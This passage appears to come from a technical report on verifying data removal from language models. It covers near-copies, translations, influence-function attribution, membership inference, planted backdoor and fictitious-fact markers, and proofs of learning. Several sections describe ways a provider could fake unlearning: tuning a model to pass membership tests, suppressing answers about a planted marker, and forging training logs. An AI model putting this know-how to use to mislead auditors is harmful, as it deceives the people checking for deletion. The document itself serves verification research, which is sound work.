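But a judge also produces false alarms, which push the count up. On MBPP it accepted 4.5 percent of the unrelated pairs, so 100 unrelated candidates for a problem would give four or five false duplicates, enough to mark almost any problem as contaminated. The MBPP result still holds because about 40 percent of the sampled candidates were duplicates, far more than false alarms could explain. For CodeForces the judge accepted none of the unrelated pairs, but only 23 were checked. The 75.9 percent is therefore probably too low,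 but it isn't a strict lower bound.

### From test questions to private and hazardous content

The search procedure and the warning about string matching also apply to unlearning, but the rates don't apply to private facts. Thousands of programmers have flattened a nested list without seeing MBPP, whereas texts that mention the woman's epilepsy mostly originate with her or people who know her, so there may be only two or three. The developer can also easily search for her name, which has no equivalent in a programming task, but that search will miss a forum post about "my neighbour in the blue house".

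Hazardous knowledge is more like the programming problems. Many people have written about the same science independently, so duplicates are likely to be common and to have no link to any named document. Duplicates are harder to define here, because a solution to a programming problem either works or doesn't, while a passage can supply a small part of a dangerous procedure. A judge that compares one pair at a time will also miss cases where several passages are harmless individually but dangerous together.

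For a private fact, the judge should also use a different definition of a duplicate, counting a passage only if it states or implies that fact, not if it is merely useful for a similar question. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of a set of murder mysteries, and its accuracy rose from 66 percent to about 86 percent on both halves. The model had learned a way of solving such puzzles, but rewordings of one woman's diagnosis teach a model nothing about another woman's.

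In a control in the same experiment, the researchers trained on the non-duplicate passages most similar to the mysteries, and accuracy stayed between 65 and 69 percent. If this result also holds for facts, a developer would not have to delete everything on the same subject.

### Near-copies that add up

Altered copies can strengthen a model's memory of a text even when no two are identical. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) give evidence of this in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, which first circulated in 2024 and has since been peer-reviewed. They generated 200 passages of 100 tokens each and inserted half of them into a collection of public-domain books. Each inserted passage appeared ten times, once unaltered and nine times with some tokens replaced. They then trained the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model on the books for one pass.

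They measured memorization with membership inference, a statistical test of whether a text was in the training data. They scored the test by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random inserted passage above a random passage they left out, so guessing gives 0.5. They also calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same AUC, and used that number to express the effect of one altered copy as a fraction of the effect of an exact copy.

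| Tokens replaced in the nine altered copies | AUC | Worth of one altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 0.964 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.923 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.875 | 0.45 |
| 50 | 0.751 | 0.19 |
| 75 | 0.676 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.612 | 0 |

The last row is the AUC from the single unaltered copy alone. Every run included that copy, so the experiment does not test what happens when a developer deletes the original and leaves the altered versions. It does show that the altered versions reinforce memorization of the original, which makes it plausible that they can also sustain it without the original.

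Full paraphrases contributed less to memorization. Those written by three language models had between 0.13 and 0.34 times the effect of an exact copy, and the effect was larger when they kept more of the original's four-word sequences. A copy with 15 tokens replaced by random ones, which damages the meaning, still had 0.43 times the effect. Shilov and colleagues conclude that this kind of memory is mostly of wording. The university news article *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026) overstates the result for paraphrases when it states that reworded text can contribute nearly as much as exact copies.

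Paraphrases could still be harmful. The test measures only the probability the model assigns to one exact string, and a model can learn a fact from a paraphrase without that string becoming more probable.

Near-copies are common in real corpora. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a public corpus of 627 billion tokens from which near-identical documents had already been removed. They took 100 sequences that each appeared about 1,000 times and searched 5 percent of the corpus for altered versions. From this sample, they estimated that the full corpus held about 4,000 altered versions per sequence within 14 edits and more than 20,000 within 50. Deleting every passage that shared a run of 50 tokens with the sequence would still leave about 2,500 within 20 edits. Some of these altered versions are not paraphrases, because they use similar wording to state different facts. For example, Wikipedia's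 articles on French communes follow one template with different names and figures.

### Translated copies

A translation may share nothing with the original except names and numbers, so methods that compare wording will rarely find it. Developers now produce translations in bulk. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) describes a training corpus of 4.8 trillion tokens, made by translating about 155 million English web pages into 36 languages. Averaged over five languages, models trained on the translations needed about 72 percent fewer tokens to match the final score of models trained on native text, so other developers have good reason to do the same. If the blog post was among those pages, the corpus contains dozens of translations of it.

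Translations are easy to find in this corpus because Idahl and colleagues stored each one with its source page's identifier. A developer can look up the post's identifier and delete every version or, better, delete the English page before translating anything. Neither helps if someone else translated the post and kept no record. The developer would then need an embedding model that works across languages. Spiesberger and colleagues used a model designed to work across languages but did not measure how well it finds translations.

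### Facts that the request leaves out

Every method so far starts from the text that the request names, but the person making the request can't see what the model has learned about her. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Confess What You Know*, tested what happens when the request doesn't match what the model has learned. They used 15 question-answer pairs about each of 20 invented authors from TOFU. The model had trained on ten of each author's pairs. One version of the simulated request named five of those ten, and a second version also named the five that the model had never seen.

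Gradient ascent on the five known pairs in the removal request cut the model's average probability for their answers from 0.995 to 0.312. The average fell only to 0.624 for the five known pairs left out of the request. It fell to 0.658 for answers about authors nobody had asked to remove, so the drop for the omitted pairs was mostly general damage. When the request also included facts the model had not been trained on, the average for these other authors fell further, to 0.412.

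Kim and colleagues suggest building the forget set from the model's own answers. They prompt it for facts about a person, split the answers into single facts, ask follow-up questions and keep the facts that recur consistently. This worked better than simpler ways of questioning, but 54 percent of the resulting items concerned things the model had not been trained on. The method also cannot show which document taught a fact. The answers are useful as extra queries in a corpus search. If they include the name of the hospital where the woman stayed and her post never did, some other document probably contains it, or the model hallucinated it.

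### Estimating what a search has missed

A search can find derivatives but can't prove that none remain, because a derivative may have ranked too low to be returned or the judge may have failed to recognise it. A developer can estimate how many remain by running the judge on a random sample of the passages that the search did not return and having people check the ones it flags.

Let s be the share of passages sampled and r the judge's recall, the share of true derivatives it recognises. If people confirm k derivatives in the sample, the estimated total is k / (s × r). If K derivatives remain, the chance of finding none is (1 − s × r)^K.

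Spiesberger and colleagues offer a starting point for estimating recall. They trained a small open model to judge duplicates, and it recognised 107 of 128 CodeForces duplicates, or 84 percent. With so few cases, the true recall could be anywhere from about 76 to 89 percent.

Suppose a developer has searched the corpus for passages on a hazardous subject (the counts here are invented). The developer sets aside the 10 million passages closest to the subject among those the search left in place, and the judge reads a random 1 percent of them. People confirm 12 derivatives in that sample. If the judge's estimated recall is 0.84, the 10 million passages contain an estimated 12 / (0.01 × 0.84), or about 1,400, derivatives. Allowing for chance in the sample and uncertainty in the recall gives a range of roughly 700 to 2,750, which is wide but enough to show that the search failed.

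The same method is of little use for the woman's diagnosis. Spiesberger and colleagues had about 350 million passages to compare with each test question. If the judge checked 100,000 passages chosen at random from a corpus that size and found no derivatives, the developer could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 12,500 remained, but the developer needs to know whether there are two or none. Even if the judge checked every passage, it would miss a lone derivative 16 percent of the time.

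The recall figure is probably too high as well. The small model was trained on the larger judge's labels, so 84 percent measures how often it matched that judge, which missed 30 percent of one kind of duplicate. For that kind, the combined recall may be nearer 60 percent, which would raise the estimate from 1,400 to about 2,000. All the labelled pairs also came from the top of an embedding ranking, and a piece of fan fiction or a passing remark in a forum may be harder to recognise than those pairs. A developer could measure recall more directly by writing a few hundred summaries, paraphrases and translations of comparable texts, hiding them in a copy of the corpus and counting how many the whole search finds. This would measure recall only for the kinds of derivative the developer thought to write.

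## Tracing what a model knows back to training documents

Training data attribution ranks documents by how much each one contributed to a particular model output, whereas a corpus search ranks them by how closely they resemble a known text. Suppose the company has deleted the blog post and retrained, but the new model still outputs the name of the woman's illness. With a reliable attribution method, a verifier could enter the sentence "She has epilepsy" and get back a list headed by the news item and the two forum posts. The company could then delete those documents, which still support the removed content. The ranking depends on the model's weights, so it might also include the post about "my neighbour in the blue house", which does not name her.

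### The influence function

The most direct way to measure a document's contribution is to delete it, retrain, and see how much the loss on the sentence rises. That rise is the leave-one-out effect, and measuring it takes one retraining per document. An influence function estimates it from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues derive the formula in a few steps in *Under the Influence* (2026).

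Let L(θ, z) be the loss on document z of a model with weights θ. Training looks for the weights θ* that minimise the average loss over all n documents:

θ* = argmin (1/n) Σ L(θ, z_i)

Now add ε L(θ, z) to this average, which changes the weight of one document z. Setting ε = 0 changes nothing, and ε = −1/n removes the document. At a minimum, the gradient (the slope of the loss with respect to each weight) is zero. The best weights for a given ε, written θ_ε, therefore satisfy

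(1/n) Σ ∇L(θ_ε, z_i) + ε ∇L(θ_ε, z) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives the rate at which the weights move:

H (dθ_ε/dε) + ∇L(θ*, z) = 0, so dθ_ε/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

Multiplying this by the slope of the loss on the query q, here the sentence about epilepsy, and setting ε = −1/n gives the estimated effect of deleting z:

change in L(q) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(θ*, q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(θ*, z).

The first factor, ∇L(θ*, q), measures how the loss on the query changes with each weight, and the last, ∇L(θ*, z), measures the same for the document. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move away from θ*. Its inverse gives more importance to directions in which the loss is nearly flat, because a single document can shift the weights further in those directions. A positive result means that deleting the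 document would raise the loss on the query, so the document helped the model on that query.

Suppose a model has one weight, θ, and loss (θ − z)²/2, and trains on the numbers 2, 4 and 9. The best θ is their mean, 5. The gradient for the number 9 is 5 − 9 = −4 and H is 1, so the formula predicts that removing 9 will move θ by −4/3, to 3.67. Retraining on 2 and 4 gives 3, so the formula is off by a third of the actual change. With 1,000 numbers, it would be off by only 0.1 percent.

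### Why the assumptions fail for large networks

The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss curves upwards in every direction there. Otherwise H may have no inverse, or the formula may describe a point that is not a minimum. Developers usually stop training a language model before it reaches a minimum, and the loss of a large network is often flat or curves downwards in some directions. The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI to add the same amount of curvature in every direction. This makes the matrix invertible, but Sindlinger and colleagues point to earlier work showing that such fixes move the estimate away from the leave-one-out effect.

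In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that they work poorly. They attributed this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a large change in a model's weights need not change its behaviour much. In one test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a mixture in which 8 percent of the examples were harmful, then traced its harmful answers back to the data. The best of three gradient-based methods ranked a harmful example first for 7.3 percent of the answers. A method that compares the model's internal activations instead of gradients did so for 97.7 percent.

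Size is a further obstacle. The Hessian of a model with 8 billion weights has 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, so nobody can store it, let alone invert it. The following methods use different shortcuts:

- TRAK compresses each document's gradient into a few thousand numbers by random projection and estimates the curvature from the products of these compressed gradients.
- EK-FAC keeps the full gradients but treats each layer separately, and it approximates a layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices.
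- TrackStar compresses gradients to about 65,000 numbers, plays down components that all questions of the same form share, and scales every gradient to the same length so that long passages do not dominate.

Researchers usually compare these methods with BM25, a standard search-engine formula that doesn't use the model. BM25 scores a document by the query words it contains, gives rare words more weight, and adjusts for the document's length.

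### Five versions of one fact

Even a perfect estimate of the leave-one-out effect would be a poor guide when several documents state the same fact. Suppose five documents give the woman's diagnosis, and a developer retrains the model with fewer and fewer of them. The probabilities here are invented, and the loss is −log p.

| Versions left in the corpus | Probability of "epilepsy" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
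| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 0 | 0.02 | 3.91 |

Removing any one of the five documents raises the loss by 0.01. The five separate effects add up to 0.05, but removing all five documents raises the loss by 3.89, more than 70 times as much. An influence function estimates only the effect of removing one document while the other four versions remain, so it would make each document look almost irrelevant.

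The verifier mainly needs the ranking, and five documents that each score 0.01 would still rank first if every other document scored zero. But a web corpus contains hundreds of millions of other documents, so if the approximation errors are as large as 0.01, many unrelated documents will rank above the five.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* with their Controlled Attribution Benchmark. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts, so the fine-tuning documents were the only possible source. In one task, the model learns functions that each return the same value for any input and are named with tokens it has never seen. For each of 50 functions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote between 1 and 50 documents in different genres, such as a tutorial, a cheat sheet and software tests. The test questions use a sentence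 form that appears in none of these documents.

Recall here means the share of a fact's N documents that a method places in its top N. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. Comparing internal activations, which did so well for Li and colleagues, also did poorly.

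The models learned the facts well, answering every test question correctly when there were five or more documents per fact. The length of training was nearly constant, so each model was trained on each fact about 200 times, whether through one document repeated 200 times or 50 documents repeated four times each. Each document therefore had less individual effect in the 50-document runs, but so did the unrelated documents it was compared with.

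In some runs, Yu and colleagues added distractors, one-line texts that copy the question's form and end in the same answer but name a different function. TRAK's recall dropped to almost zero at every level of redundancy, and EK-FAC's also fell. A distractor may make the answer more probable, since it trains the model to end that kind of sentence with that value. But it does not state the fact, so deleting it would be a poor way to remove the fact.

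The benchmark's other task teaches rules for sorting objects, such as sending suitcases with a red strap to one queue and all other suitcases to another. No standard gradient-based method scored above 0.32 on this task. BM25 did well on both tasks because each function name, and each rule's set of property words, identifies the right documents. A person's rare surname would do the same, but the forum post about the neighbour in the blue house contains no such word.

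### A repair and its prospects at full scale

When Yu and colleagues looked at scores for single tokens, they found that the evidence for a fact sat in a few tokens and that the usual method diluted it by averaging over the whole document. The ordinary loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, then

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p / (1 − p))).

The left side is the gradient of the ordinary loss, and the right side contains the gradient of the negative log-odds. Both point in the same direction, but the ordinary gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. At p = 0.99, it is a hundredth of the log-odds gradient. The model confidently predicts tokens that state a well-learned fact, so these tokens add almost nothing to the document's score.

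The researchers therefore switched to log-odds gradients and scored each document by only its highest-scoring tokens. To illustrate the effect, they used a simple method that multiplies the two gradients and ignores curvature. On functions with 50 documents each plus distractors, its recall was 0.01. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised recall to 0.30, switching only to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Across six methods, the combined change added between 35 and 72 percentage points on average.

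They also tried an older benchmark of real facts, FTRACE-TREX, where they removed the top-ranked documents, retrained, and measured how far the model's accuracy dropped. When they removed the most documents, log-odds gradients increased TRAK's drop from 8 to 40 percent. Both changes together increased EK-FAC's drop from 30 to 46 percent. Here, keeping only the top tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction.

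The full repair probably would not carry over to pretraining. Yu and colleagues ranked at most a few thousand documents per model, and their test answers were single tokens. They could also see which number of top tokens worked best, and that number differed between tasks. A developer who does not already know the right documents cannot tune it.

The tracing method TRAK performed far worse on a larger collection in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024). Its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the first supporting text, fell from 0.401 when it picked supporting sentences out of about 300 candidates to 0.001 with 19.6 million candidates.

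Storage is another limit on top-token scoring. Chang and colleagues stored one compressed gradient for each of the 365 million passages in C4, a public web corpus, in an 87-terabyte index. The passages average about 440 tokens, so an index with one gradient per token would need roughly 38,000 terabytes. The alternative is to reprocess the whole corpus for every new set of questions.

Log-odds gradients need no extra storage, and they are the part of the repair that clearly helped on real facts. But Chang and colleagues found that ordinary loss gradients worked better at their scale than TRAK's measure, which is closely related to log-odds. They attribute TRAK's failure mostly to correcting that measure once per document instead of once per token, and to not scaling gradients to the same length. Yu and colleagues work token by token, which may avoid the first problem, but their version would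 need to be tested on a pretraining corpus.

### Stating a fact and influencing the model

Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar for that scale. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which has 160 billion tokens, and searched all of it for the sources of 5,415 facts. BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.687 versus 0.338. It put at least one such passage in its top ten for 84.5 percent of the facts, compared with 51.5 percent for TrackStar.

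TrackStar did better than BM25 when the researchers measured the effect on the model, reversing the earlier order. They trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. TrackStar's passages raised that probability by an average of 2.11 percentage points, and BM25's by 0.83.

Many of the passages TrackStar retrieves are only indirectly relevant. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly answered Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu. The model may have guessed the city from the name. The top results also contained fewer passages that state the fact when the fact was among the most frequent. Chang and colleagues suggest that the model learns these facts early, so their gradients have almost vanished by the end of training.

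The one-step test does not prove that TrackStar's list is better for deleting a fact. The test measures the effect of showing the model a passage again, which is small if the passage states a fact the model has already learned well. Removing that passage and all its equivalents could still have a large effect, as in the table of five versions.

BM25's lead also depends on shared words. Jiao, Pan and colleagues argue in *DATE-LM* (2025) that earlier benchmarks favoured it because the supporting texts repeat the question's words. They replaced names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google in place of Microsoft, and used models trained on the resulting false facts. The table gives the share of supporting texts that each kind of method placed in its top 50.

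| Model | BM25 | Similar internal activations | Weakest gradient method | Best gradient method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.465 | 0.500 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.465 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.226 | 0.626 |

When the wording overlapped less, gradient methods mostly beat BM25, but on the largest model the weakest gradient method did worse than BM25, and comparing activations did as well as the best gradient method. The two studies are consistent if word matching does best only when the right documents share a distinctive word with the query. A verifier looking for the news item, which names the woman, should start with BM25. Attribution is more promising for documents that paraphrase or leave out the name, but Jiao and colleagues tested it on small sets of texts, so their figures do not show how well it would find one forum post among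 billions of pages.

### Rankings checked by retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues used retraining to check influence scores. They trained small GPT-2-style models on a full corpus, trained them again without the sentences with a chosen property, and tested whether influence functions ranked those sentences highest. The properties included grammatical patterns and facts such as a person's birthplace. For each fact the full model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that named both entities, such as Paris and France. They also removed sentences that named only one entity, unless that entity had 30,000 or more mentions.

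The model trained on all of Wikipedia knew 20.5 percent of 3,221 facts, or about 660. The model trained on the filtered text missed only 261 of these, so it still knew about 400, even though the researchers had removed every sentence they had matched to those facts. The overall score fell by only 3.2 points because the filtered model also got some new facts right. It probably still got the 400 right because the search missed some alternative names or because the model made informed guesses from related text. Blind guessing can't explain them, because a fact counted only if the model ranked the right answer first in three different wordings.

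For the facts that did disappear, influence functions recovered the removed sentences only weakly. At most 26 percent of the top ten results named both entities on Wikipedia, and at most 35 percent on a second corpus. The figure reached 86 percent for one grammatical pattern. For facts traced with K-FAC, a simpler form of EK-FAC, about two thirds of the top Wikipedia results named only one of the entities.

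These percentages somewhat understate how well the methods work, because a sentence that names only one entity can also help a model learn the fact, and the filter had removed many such sentences. They also overstate performance in one respect, because the methods searched a sample of 5 million sentences plus the removed ones instead of the whole corpus. The researchers trained each model only once.

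In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) took another approach to finding which documents teach a model a fact. They used early checkpoints (saved copies) of the open OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, and picked facts that a model had learned between one checkpoint and the next. Then they replaced some of the training documents from that interval and repeated the training.

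Replacing every document that mentioned both entities of a fact, at most 4.7 percent of the documents, made the models less accurate on these facts. But their accuracy stayed 30.7 to 66.5 points above that of always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity completely prevented the models from learning the facts. This affected 17 to 44 percent of the documents, yet accuracy on other facts hardly changed.

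For multiple-choice questions, which often have no clear pair of entities, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that a search method (BM25 or the embedding-based DPR) ranked highest for each question. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers to questions the model had just learned.

| Model and question set | Same documents again | BM25's documents replaced | DPR's documents replaced | Always the most common answer |
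|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.9 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 | 27.6 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 | 25.0 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 | 26.9 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 | 27.6 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 | 25.0 |

Both searches found documents that contributed to the learning, but removing them was not enough to prevent it. Early trials with 2,000 documents per question gave similar results. The remaining knowledge may have come from earlier training, which the researchers left unchanged, or from documents that help only in combination. The experiments covered short stretches near the start of training, so they do not show how much of a fact would survive if a developer removed the same kinds of documents from the entire corpus.

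The column for unchanged documents shows that repeating the same training on the same documents made the model miss between 10 and 22 percent of the questions it had originally answered correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues attribute this to small random differences in how the processors share the work. If chance alone has effects that large, retraining once with one document left out gives almost no evidence about that document's effect.

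In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) kept the training documents but replaced the names of people, places and other entities with placeholders such as PERSON184. They then trained models from scratch on up to 20 billion tokens. Without a passage to consult, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 3.8 percent of the questions in LAMA, a test of factual recall, compared with 40.3 percent for the same model trained on the original text. With a passage, it did slightly better than the ordinary model.

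The software missed 10 to 13 percent of the names and left descriptions such as "the 44th President" in place. The standard test procedure of Cohen and colleagues also puts placeholders in the questions, and a model asked where PERSON1 was born can't use anything it has learned about a particular person. The collapse in scores therefore overstates how much knowledge was missing from the weights, and it doesn't show that the models learned little from the names and descriptions left in the text.

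Removing everything that mentions a name is more realistic for a private person than for a country. Perhaps a dozen pages name the woman with epilepsy, and the company could delete them all, though this would also remove harmless facts about her job. Deleting every page that mentions a famous novel's characters would remove far more material that nobody objected to.

### From a ranking to further deletion

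If the developer used an approximate unlearning method, the verifier should run attribution on the model from before unlearning. Influence functions assume that the weights are near a minimum of the training loss, and methods such as gradient ascent move them away from one. The verifier also needs the weights and the full training corpus, so an outside auditor can do this only with the developer's cooperation.

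Attribution is useful for producing a list of documents for people to check. Reviewers can combine its top results with those from BM25 and a search by meaning, confirm which documents reveal the diagnosis, and add them to the forget set. If the company retrains and the model still outputs the diagnosis, they can run the search again. Later rounds may be easier, because each remaining version has a larger effect once the others are gone.

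A single confirmed document refutes a claim that the company removed every version, but an empty list is much weaker evidence for that claim. Suppose five versions remain and a method finds each with probability 0.45, which is EK-FAC's recall with 50 documents per fact. If its successes are independent, it finds all five less than 2 percent of the time. Even a method that finds each version 95 percent of the time would miss at least one in 23 percent of cases. And if the model infers the diagnosis from several documents that each contain only a hint, the method may have no supporting document to find.

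## What membership tests, planted markers and deletion records can prove

Corpus search and attribution need the developer's cooperation, but the woman with epilepsy, or an auditor acting for her, often has only the finished model and whatever records the company agrees to show. Xue and colleagues divide the checks open to such a person into behavioral and parametric ones. Behavioral checks compare the model's responses with those of a model that never saw the forget set. Parametric checks examine the weights, or the record of the training that produced them. They are usually more reliable but need more access and computing time. Xue and colleagues define verification as a yes-or-no function V(w′, D_f) of the unlearned model and the forget set, so derivatives such as the news item are outside its scope.

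### Membership inference

In a membership inference test, the auditor scores the post, most simply by the model's average loss per token, which tends to be lower for texts in the training data. The auditor also scores comparable posts that the model never saw and picks a threshold τ that only 5 percent of them fall below, which sets the false-positive rate at 5 percent. If the post's score is below τ, the auditor concludes that the company trained on it. The detection rate, the share of real training texts that fall below τ, depends on how strongly the model memorised them.

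The detection rate is likely to be low for a document that appears once. In the experiment by Shilov and colleagues, a single unaltered copy gave an AUC of only 0.612, where guessing gives 0.5. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the test would detect about 10 percent of training texts at a 5 percent false-positive rate. It would then report "absent" for 95 percent of the texts a company deleted and for 90 percent of those it kept. An auditor who started at even odds should be only 51 percent confident of deletion after that result. A result of "present" is somewhat stronger evidence, and should make the auditor 67 percent confident that the company kept the post. A publisher can get a much clearer answer by averaging the scores of thousands of articles, but the woman can't do this with one post.

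These error rates also apply only if the post and the comparison posts differ in nothing except whether the company trained on them, which isn't true when derivatives of the post survive. The losses below are invented, with τ = 2.5.

| What the corpus contains | Loss on the post | Test result | Model gives the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The post | 2.3 | Present | Yes |
| No version of it | 2.9 | Absent | No |
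| A repost with a few words changed | 2.4 | Present | Yes |
| A news item in different words | 2.8 | Absent | Yes |

In the third row, the company deleted the post and the test wrongly indicates that it did not. In the last row, the test is right about the post, but the model still reveals her illness.

A provider can also adjust a model specifically to pass the membership test. Xue and colleagues describe methods that do this until the test can no longer pick out the forget set, and they warn that the outcome depends heavily on the strength of the test. For example, gradient ascent might raise the loss on the post to 9, higher than any retrained model would show, and a simple threshold would still count the post as absent.

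One variant in the survey comes closer to testing the content claim. For models that handle both images and text, it compares what the model writes about a person with a Wikipedia-style summary, by meaning instead of wording. Its developers call it implicit membership inference, but a close match is evidence that the model has the content, whichever document supplied it.

### Planted markers

A data owner can plant a marker in her text before publishing it and test a model for it later. If she chooses the marker at random, a model that wasn't trained on the text can produce it only by chance, so she knows the test's false-positive rate.

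One kind of marker is a backdoor, which works like the white patch in the experiment by Goel and colleagues. The data owner adds a trigger to some of her examples and labels them wrongly. After requesting deletion, she checks whether the trigger still produces the wrong label. Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran this test on small image classifiers in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (2024). On CIFAR-10, the probability of mistaking the unchanged model for an unlearned one was about 5 × 10⁻²⁰.

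For text, the owner can insert a random string of characters or repeat a fixed passage. WaterDrum, another method in the survey by Xue and colleagues, uses a secret key to embed a pattern in the text. Models trained on the text reproduce the pattern in their output, and the owner detects it with her key. These markers are unlikely to reach a summary, because someone retelling the post in their own words wouldn't copy a random string and couldn't reproduce a keyed pattern.

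An invented fact has a better chance. Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted a dish called Heritage Pie, which comes from Argentina and contains pheasant, okra and papaya. They had one language model list 50 options for each attribute, picked the attributes at random, and had another model write many different documents about the pie. With four attributes, there are 6.25 million possible combinations. To test a model, they compared its loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 control statements with other random attributes:

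z = (loss on planted fact − mean loss on controls) / standard deviation of control losses.

A z-score below −1.7 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.05. In models with 160 million parameters trained on 100 million tokens, the fact became detectable once the researchers inserted at least 256 documents, less than 0.1 percent of the data. The signal weakened as they enlarged the corpus to a billion tokens.

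They also continued training OLMo-7B on 100 million tokens plus 1,000 documents about the pie. The z-score was −5.4, and still −4.6 after they fine-tuned the model to answer trivia questions. Many commercial services do not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers also asked the model about the pie directly. It named the right attributes 76.5 percent of the time, far above chance (here a high z-score, 15.8, indicates recall).

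Identical copies of one document gave the strongest signal. More varied documents gave weaker ones, but the difference shrank as the number of documents grew. The marker can therefore survive rewording that keeps the fact. Whether a derivative keeps the marker depends on how someone made it. Cui and colleagues propose hiding the marker on the web page from ordinary visitors. A program that paraphrases or translates scraped pages might well keep the pie. A reporter reading the page in a browser wouldn't see it, so her news item would include the diagnosis but not the pie. After the company deletes the post and retrains, the marker test would correctly find nothing, but the model would still name the illness.

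Cui and colleagues tested whether models had learned a marker, which is different from verifying deletion. To verify deletion, the owner would need a strong result before her request and none afterwards. That is a lot to expect from one blog post, since the experiments needed hundreds of documents. A provider that discovers the pie could also suppress answers about it and leave the rest of the page's influence untouched. DuplexGuard, also in the survey, instead uses a backdoor that stays inactive while the forget set influences the model and starts working only after removal. That should be harder to fake by suppressing answers.

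### Records of retraining

A parametric check can require the company to document how it trained the model. In a proof of learning, the developer keeps a log of saved weights, the batch of examples used at each step, and the update rule. An auditor recomputes steps such as

w_{t+1} = w_t − η (1/b) Σ ∇L(w_t, x_i),

where η is the step size and b is the number of examples in the batch. The auditor accepts a step if the result is within a distance ε of the logged weights, which allows for rounding differences between processors. For a proof of unlearning, the log must start from random weights, and no batch may contain the deleted document.

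*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed how a company could forge a training log that leaves out a deleted post, without retraining the model. The company only needs to replace each batch in its original log that contained the post with another that has nearly the same average gradient, and it can leave the model's weights unchanged.

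Large batches make this easier. If the gradients of single examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b, and Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(‖batch average − overall mean‖ ≥ ε) ≤ σ²/(bε²).

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, the bound is 1 percent. Two independent batches are both within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98 percent of the time. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, Thudi and colleagues found replacement batches with errors of about 10⁻⁶. The error stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew the replacements from only 1,000 of the 60,000 images.

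The same weights can thus come from a dataset with the blog post or one without it. Thudi and colleagues conclude that nobody can establish unlearning by inspecting weights or logs alone, and that auditors must verify the procedure itself. They compare training to building a castle from Lego bricks borrowed from friends. If two friends lent identical bricks and one wants hers back, the builder can return the spare and leave the castle alone. Similarly, if a text corpus contains an identical repost of the blog post, the original can be removed from the corpus and the weights left unchanged.

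### Forgery and its detection

Later work suggests that forged logs are easier to catch. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured the rounding noise from recomputing training steps. Existing forgeries often left errors several orders of magnitude larger, so an auditor who set the allowed error, ε, at the noise level would reject them. The paper also discusses a stricter proposal by Baluta and colleagues, who argue for ε = 0 and prove that existing forgeries can't meet it. An auditor would need the original hardware and software to apply that standard.

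Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, calculated how rare suitable replacements are. Under their assumptions, the volume of data points whose gradient is within ε of the target shrinks at least as fast as ε^((d−r)/2). Here d is the data's dimension, and r is roughly the number of directions in which changing the data barely changes the gradient. With d = 10 and r = 2, the exponent is 4, so making ε ten times smaller cuts the bound by a factor of 10,000. A forger would have to construct unusual data, which statistical tests could detect.

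Reposts and paraphrases of the removed post weaken this reply. An exact repost has the same gradient as the post, so replacing the post with it passes even at ε = 0, and no such test would flag it because it is ordinary text. The only thing the auditor might notice is that the repost appears twice as often as other documents. A paraphrase would be a less exact substitute.

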